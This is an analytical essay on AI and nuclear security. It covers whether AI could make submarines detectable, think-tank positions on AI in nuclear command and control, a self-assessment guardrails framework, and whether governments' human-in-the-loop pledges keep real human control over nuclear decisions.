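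In her 2022 article, Bajema says least about how fear of losing submarines could lead to an early strike. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, told her that threatened countries might build more weapons or find other ways to protect the ones they had. Both responses take years. A leader who fired first in a crisis for fear of losing the submarines would start the nuclear war they exist to prevent, so doing it would make sense only to someone nearly certain that an attack was coming. Sending submarines to sea should reduce the pressure to strike first, because they are safer there than in port, where satellites can see them. But the other side may mistake a sudden departure for preparation to attack.

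Gower called active tracking of second-strike forces "about as escalatory as you might imagine". During the Cold War, the Americans and British routinely tracked Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and he said they did this only because they believed the Soviets would not notice. He considered this dangerously arrogant. This history suggests that tracking need not cause a war, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the tracked side knows.

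A conventional war at sea seems a more likely route to escalation. American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines might threaten or sink an SSBN in the same waters, which is the kind of entanglement that Acton described. Sylvia Mishra of the European Leadership Network warned Bajema that a navy might also mistake a commercial underwater drone for a hostile one. Both could happen even if AI never makes the oceans transparent. Mishra proposed a code of conduct for surveillance, and Bajema ended by suggesting that nuclear powers agree to limit their searches for submarines. Such limits would be hard to verify, since navies track submarines in secret.

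### Sanchez's reply

Eli Sanchez, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard with a doctorate in nuclear engineering, makes the most direct challenge to the technical part of this argument. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, an MIT seminar abstract, he describes surveying the technologies that analysts cite most often and making order-of-magnitude estimates of what each could do. Such estimates are rough, but they can distinguish a technology that falls short by a factor of two from one that falls short by a factor of a million. His abstracts include the conclusions but not the figures.

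He found that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the problems that now limit detection. That fits Bajema's account of magnetic detectors. A more sensitive instrument may detect a fainter submarine, but it will also pick up more of the natural variation that hides submarines.

Lidar and space-based sensors would need advances far beyond what Sanchez considers plausible. Suppose, as an illustration with figures that are not his, that seawater removes half of a laser's light every 10 metres. Light that travels 200 metres down to a submarine and back would return at about a trillionth of its original strength, and doubling the laser's power would add only 5 metres to the depth it could reach.

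The exception was AI applied to passive sonar, where Sanchez expects "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary" progress. In the earlier example of the 300,000 squares, even an impressive tenfold cut in false alarms would leave more than three-quarters of the contacts false. Sanchez based his forecast on algorithms in the unclassified literature. Navies may have better ones, and AI is improving fast enough that the forecast could become outdated. His objections to lidar should hold for longer, because software cannot recover light that does not return to the sensor.

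Bajema gave prominence to Gower's view that commercial satellites were the most substantial shift in detection, whereas Sanchez thinks sensors in space won't meaningfully help to find SSBNs. Her 2024 remark about how easily AI spots anomalies is also hard to reconcile with his modest expectations.

They may also differ about combining sensors. Bajema accepted in 2022 that no single method would be enough and hoped AI could combine them, while Sanchez's seminar abstract describes an assessment of each technology. Several weak signals can add up to a strong one, so assessing each sensor alone doesn't fully answer her argument. But each sensor still has to detect something from the submarine, and by Sanchez's account most would add very little.

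Bajema and Sanchez disagree less about timing than their titles suggest. Bajema wrote in 2022 that the vastness of the ocean would protect submarines "for some years to come". The Belfer Center's summary of the 2026 article says that Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat to "currently survivable" SSBNs, which leaves open the possibility that noisier submarines are already at risk. Bajema could accept all of that. In the *International Security* abstract, Sanchez goes further and calls a threat "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. This conflicts with the Australian forecast for 2050, which Bajema reported in both articles without fully adopting. Neither author offers much evidence about the 2080s, when submarines now entering service may still be on patrol.

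## The Council's positions on nuclear command and control

The Council doesn't seem to have a formal policy on AI in NC3. Apart from the handbook, the main evidence of its views is a paper by John Gower, an interview with Mallory Stewart, who now runs the Council, and short descriptions of its staff's work. Gower, whom Bajema quoted on the difficulty of tracking submarines, wrote about nuclear risk for the Council before she joined it. He commanded two submarines and is a senior adviser to the Council's Nolan Center, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *John Gower*.

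### Gower's code

In January 2019 the Council published Gower's proposal for a code of conduct for nuclear-armed states. He revised it that October as *Improving Nuclear Strategic Stability Through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (2019). He feared that a conventional war could turn nuclear through misunderstanding. He listed machine learning and AI as "possible accelerating complicators" but wrote almost nothing else about AI in the paper.

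Governments have never agreed on what strategic stability means, so Gower proposed a narrower measure, "nuclear strategic stability." It is high when the risk of a conflict starting with nuclear weapons, or escalating to them, is as low as states can make it. He wanted governments to judge every change in weapons, posture or declared policy by this measure. He also thought some Cold War beliefs were overdue for scrutiny, including that a wider range of nuclear options makes the world safer.

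Four of the code's ten points bear directly on NC3:

- Leaders should have enough clear channels to reach one another in a crisis.
- Nuclear-armed states should reassure others that political leaders control the weapons and the procedures for releasing them.
- They should keep their weapons at the lowest readiness that fits their declared policy.
- They should seek an agreement to isolate strategic sensors and command systems from attack and from "entanglement with emerging technology" that could cause a misreading.

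Gower came closest to a position on AI in NC3 in his point about isolation, which is ambiguous. He may have meant only that countries shouldn't threaten each other's warning satellites with new weapons. Taken literally, the agreement would also keep new technology out of a country's own sensors and command systems, which would rule out much of what US Strategic Command wants from AI. Gower didn't list the technologies he meant or explain how anyone would verify compliance.

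Keeping nuclear forces at lower readiness could strengthen human control considerably without any rule about AI. If a country doesn't plan to launch on warning, its leader may have hours or days to find out whether an alarm is real, and an error in the software that scored the alarm is less likely to be fatal.

Gower also wanted each state to simplify its arsenal to a single strategic system, under political control and as invulnerable as possible. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and Gower has argued elsewhere, as Bianco and Paul note, that this spared it some complications in NC3. But if an enemy learned to find submarines, a possibility Bajema has asked about, a country that relied on them alone would have no other nuclear force to fall back on, which would undermine Gower's plan.

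The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, listed a code of this kind first among seven options in a discussion paper on reducing nuclear risk. Gower signed his own paper and argued parts of it in the first person. There is no sign that the Council adopted the code as its policy.

### Stewart and the current staff

Stewart ran the State Department's arms control bureau from April 2022 to January 2025, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Mallory Stewart*, and then joined the Council as executive vice president. She has since become chief executive, according to *Mallory Stewart*, a profile from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), and *America's Strategic Risks*, the Foreign Policy Association's listing for an event with her on 30 September 2026.

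In July 2025, when she was still executive vice president, Stewart discussed AI and nuclear weapons at a meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports the conversation. She named three dangers: AI that makes the decisions, AI that an enemy can hack, and AI that hallucinates, or presents false output as true. She wanted as much risk reduction and resilience as possible, followed by constant re-evaluation, but she thought cutting AI off entirely was "also a problem".

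Stewart doubted that governments could regulate AI the way they regulate nuclear weapons. She said AI's underlying capacity changes, while a nuclear weapon's stays the same even as weapons programmes change. If she is right, engineers would have to retest an AI system in NC3 after every model update, together with everything that uses its output, because an updated model is in effect a new component.

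This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Gower's code, which would keep AI out of the sensors and command systems altogether. Gower and Stewart may not disagree, since Stewart was talking about AI in general when she warned against cutting it off. Both were giving their own opinions, although Stewart's are now a better guide to the Council's direction.

The nearest thing to an institutional statement is a call for fellowship applicants. In 2025 the Converging Risks Lab began a project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, on national security and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people). The call, which survives in MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*, urges decision-makers to keep pace with the technology to maintain control, "ensuring the human stays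 in the loop". It mentions neither nuclear weapons nor Bajema. The fellowship was for mid-career Americans and due to run from November 2025 to July 2026, with six classes, two scenario exercises and a day of games about escalation involving superintelligence.

Other staff work on human judgment more broadly. Caroline Baxter, the Lab's director, leads its work on how AI affects human cognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Kevin Cutright, a retired army officer who taught philosophy at West Point, studies generative AI in national security for the Council. His biography in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* describes an interest in how AI should "most often support, not supplant, human judgment". This wording allows for exceptions, and the biography doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

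### How much came from Bajema

None of the Council texts above cites or adopts Bajema's work, so the claim that she shaped these positions is at most plausible, not documented. Gower's code couldn't have drawn on the handbook, which appeared three years later.

The best documentation comes from outside the Council. In their 2024 report for the European Leadership Network, Bianco and Paul cite the handbook and name Bajema and Gower as its authors and the Nolan Center as its publisher, which is good independent evidence of who wrote it. They date it to 2012, but this must be a slip, because their link leads to a file labelled December 2022. They cite it only for the general statement that EDTs could fundamentally change nuclear operations and how nuclear command and control works. They evidently consulted the handbook, but one footnote is weak evidence that they built their framework on it.

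Her work could plausibly have influenced the framework in other ways. The Council led the methods strand in the first phase of the network's project, and Bianco and Paul took their six technologies from that phase. Gower also attended the 2021 workshop. Ideas could have passed between the two organisations through any of these routes, and the network could equally have influenced the handbook. Gower, who co-wrote the handbook, had already called for isolating command systems from new technology in 2019, so that concern may have come from him.

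There is no evidence that Stewart's views or the fellowship came from Bajema. Stewart had worked on arms control in government for years, and an interest in keeping humans in control is too common to trace to one source. The handbook also could not have inspired the American promise to keep a human in the loop, because the Pentagon published that promise in October 2022, two months before the handbook's date.

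### The Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework

Bianco and Paul designed the framework to help a government examine its own nuclear decision-making. It covers the same six technologies as the 2021 workshop. It excludes hypersonic missiles, partly because experts dispute how much these add to what advanced ballistic and cruise missiles can already do.

A government begins with a list of 15 risks on three levels. Three come from the technology itself: malfunction, cyber attack and too little computing power on the battlefield. Five are operational risks, such as automation bias and poor training, which arise when people use the technology. The other seven are strategic and include loss of trust between states, rushed deployment to keep up with a rival, and dependence on the private companies that own the technology.

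Bianco and Paul then match each risk with "guardrails" of up to four kinds: continuing assessment, training, best practices and public pledges. A checklist of open-ended questions helps officials judge whether they have dealt with the risk. The guardrails are mainly for discussions with the United States, Britain and France. A government reluctant to adopt them can still use the questions in private.

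An invented example shows how the levels connect. Suppose an AI warning system malfunctions and sometimes reports a missile that isn't there. Operators who have never seen it fail may pass the warning on without checking, and a rival who sees forces going on alert may respond in kind. A government could address the malfunction by testing the system on unusual data, the operators' trust by including false warnings in exercises, and the rival's response by setting up a hotline. The matching questions might be how often the system has been wrong and whether its operators know.

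Governments can use the framework immediately, without negotiating. Bianco and Paul chose this approach because they thought arms control talks had little prospect of success. But outsiders can't tell whether a government asked the questions honestly or acted on the answers, so a rival has little reason to feel safer. Bianco and Paul also proposed discussions among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they accepted that the framework's success would depend on whether political leaders and military operators adopted it.

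Bianco and Paul want governments to examine the combined effects of technologies, but their framework lists 15 separate risks, which makes it easy to tick them off one by one. A team could approve two sensors individually and overlook the data feed they share. Bianco and Paul also suggest having several AIs check one another's sources and reasoning, but this would help only if the AIs didn't share training data, software or sensor readings.

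### What governments have promised

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment at the United Nations that year. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) quotes the three countries' commitment, which doesn't mention AI.

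The word "informing" is important because it extends the promise to warning and assessment, where much of the distortion would occur. Later commitments have not always gone as far. Shanahan notes that the State Department put similar language in a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they made a narrower statement, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement prompted *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024). It isn't binding, and it would allow AI to do everything up to the decision itself.

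Shanahan calls this statement and the informal international consensus forming around it an important beginning. Writing in September 2025, he thought a formal agreement to bar AI from authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch was unlikely in the near term. He also said it was not yet clear whether current or future administrations would follow through.

The Council's published views are compatible with all these promises. In his code, Gower asked states to protect the sensors and command systems on which a decision depends, whereas Biden and Xi addressed only the decision.

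### Whether human control is enough

A president can personally decide whether to use nuclear weapons and still have little control over the decision. Suppose four radars cover the same part of the sky and only one detects a missile. An AI program wrongly classifies the other three as faulty and discards their readings, so the president's briefing shows one missile track and a high confidence score. An officer reviews the briefing, and the president decides alone. Both steps have a human in the loop, but neither person knows that three radars detected nothing.

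NTI (2025) interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology after its advisers suggested that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient" because new technology can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. The host of CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* described an emerging view that AI will influence nuclear decisions "whether decision-makers realize it or not".

Shanahan explains how this could happen even if no government put AI into NC3. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an enemy's troop movements. The summary might go into a broader assessment, and the assessment into a nuclear briefing, without anyone noting that AI had helped to write it. An error could pass through several systems and reach the president, who would have no reason to ask about it. Shanahan wants anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports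 nuclear options to disclose it.

In September 2025 Shanahan judged that language models were too brittle and opaque for this kind of analysis. That may be the first part of his argument to become outdated, because the models keep improving. His worry about hidden influence doesn't depend on that judgment. Analysts will use a better model more often and probably check it less, so its rare mistakes could spread further.

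The case for using AI also concerns information. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, help to verify arms control agreements and make weapons safer, though he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in a launch. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes that judgment but favours limited use.

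Cyber defence is probably the strongest example. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that work to incorporate AI into NC3 cybersecurity is continuing. In the earlier case of two alarms that share a corrupted data feed, a program that caught the malware in time could prevent the mistake. Read literally, Gower's code requires keeping AI out of NC3, which would give up that protection while attackers could still use AI.

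In 2024, Scharre and Depp argued that AI in nuclear operations offered both opportunities and risks. In June 2026, they found that it was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon and that governments had made modest progress on human control. These findings are reassuring about machines that launch weapons, but less so about AI's hidden influence. The Pentagon has been concentrating on AI for planning and intelligence analysis, which it has used in the war with Iran, and Shanahan worries about these neighbouring systems. Scharre and Depp also reported AI in NC3 cybersecurity, which weakens Shanahan's statement, nine months earlier, that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3.

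The two sides could agree on many practical safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could stop a machine from acting but wouldn't correct a misleading briefing. Audits might find the discarded radar readings if auditors could examine the neighbouring intelligence systems as well as NC3.

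The Nobel laureates whom Stewart joined in Chicago asked that any decision to use nuclear weapons involve two people and allow more time to determine whether the information was reliable. A second person would be a useful check on a reckless leader. The extra time would probably help more when a briefing is wrong, because two people who read the same screen can make the same mistake.
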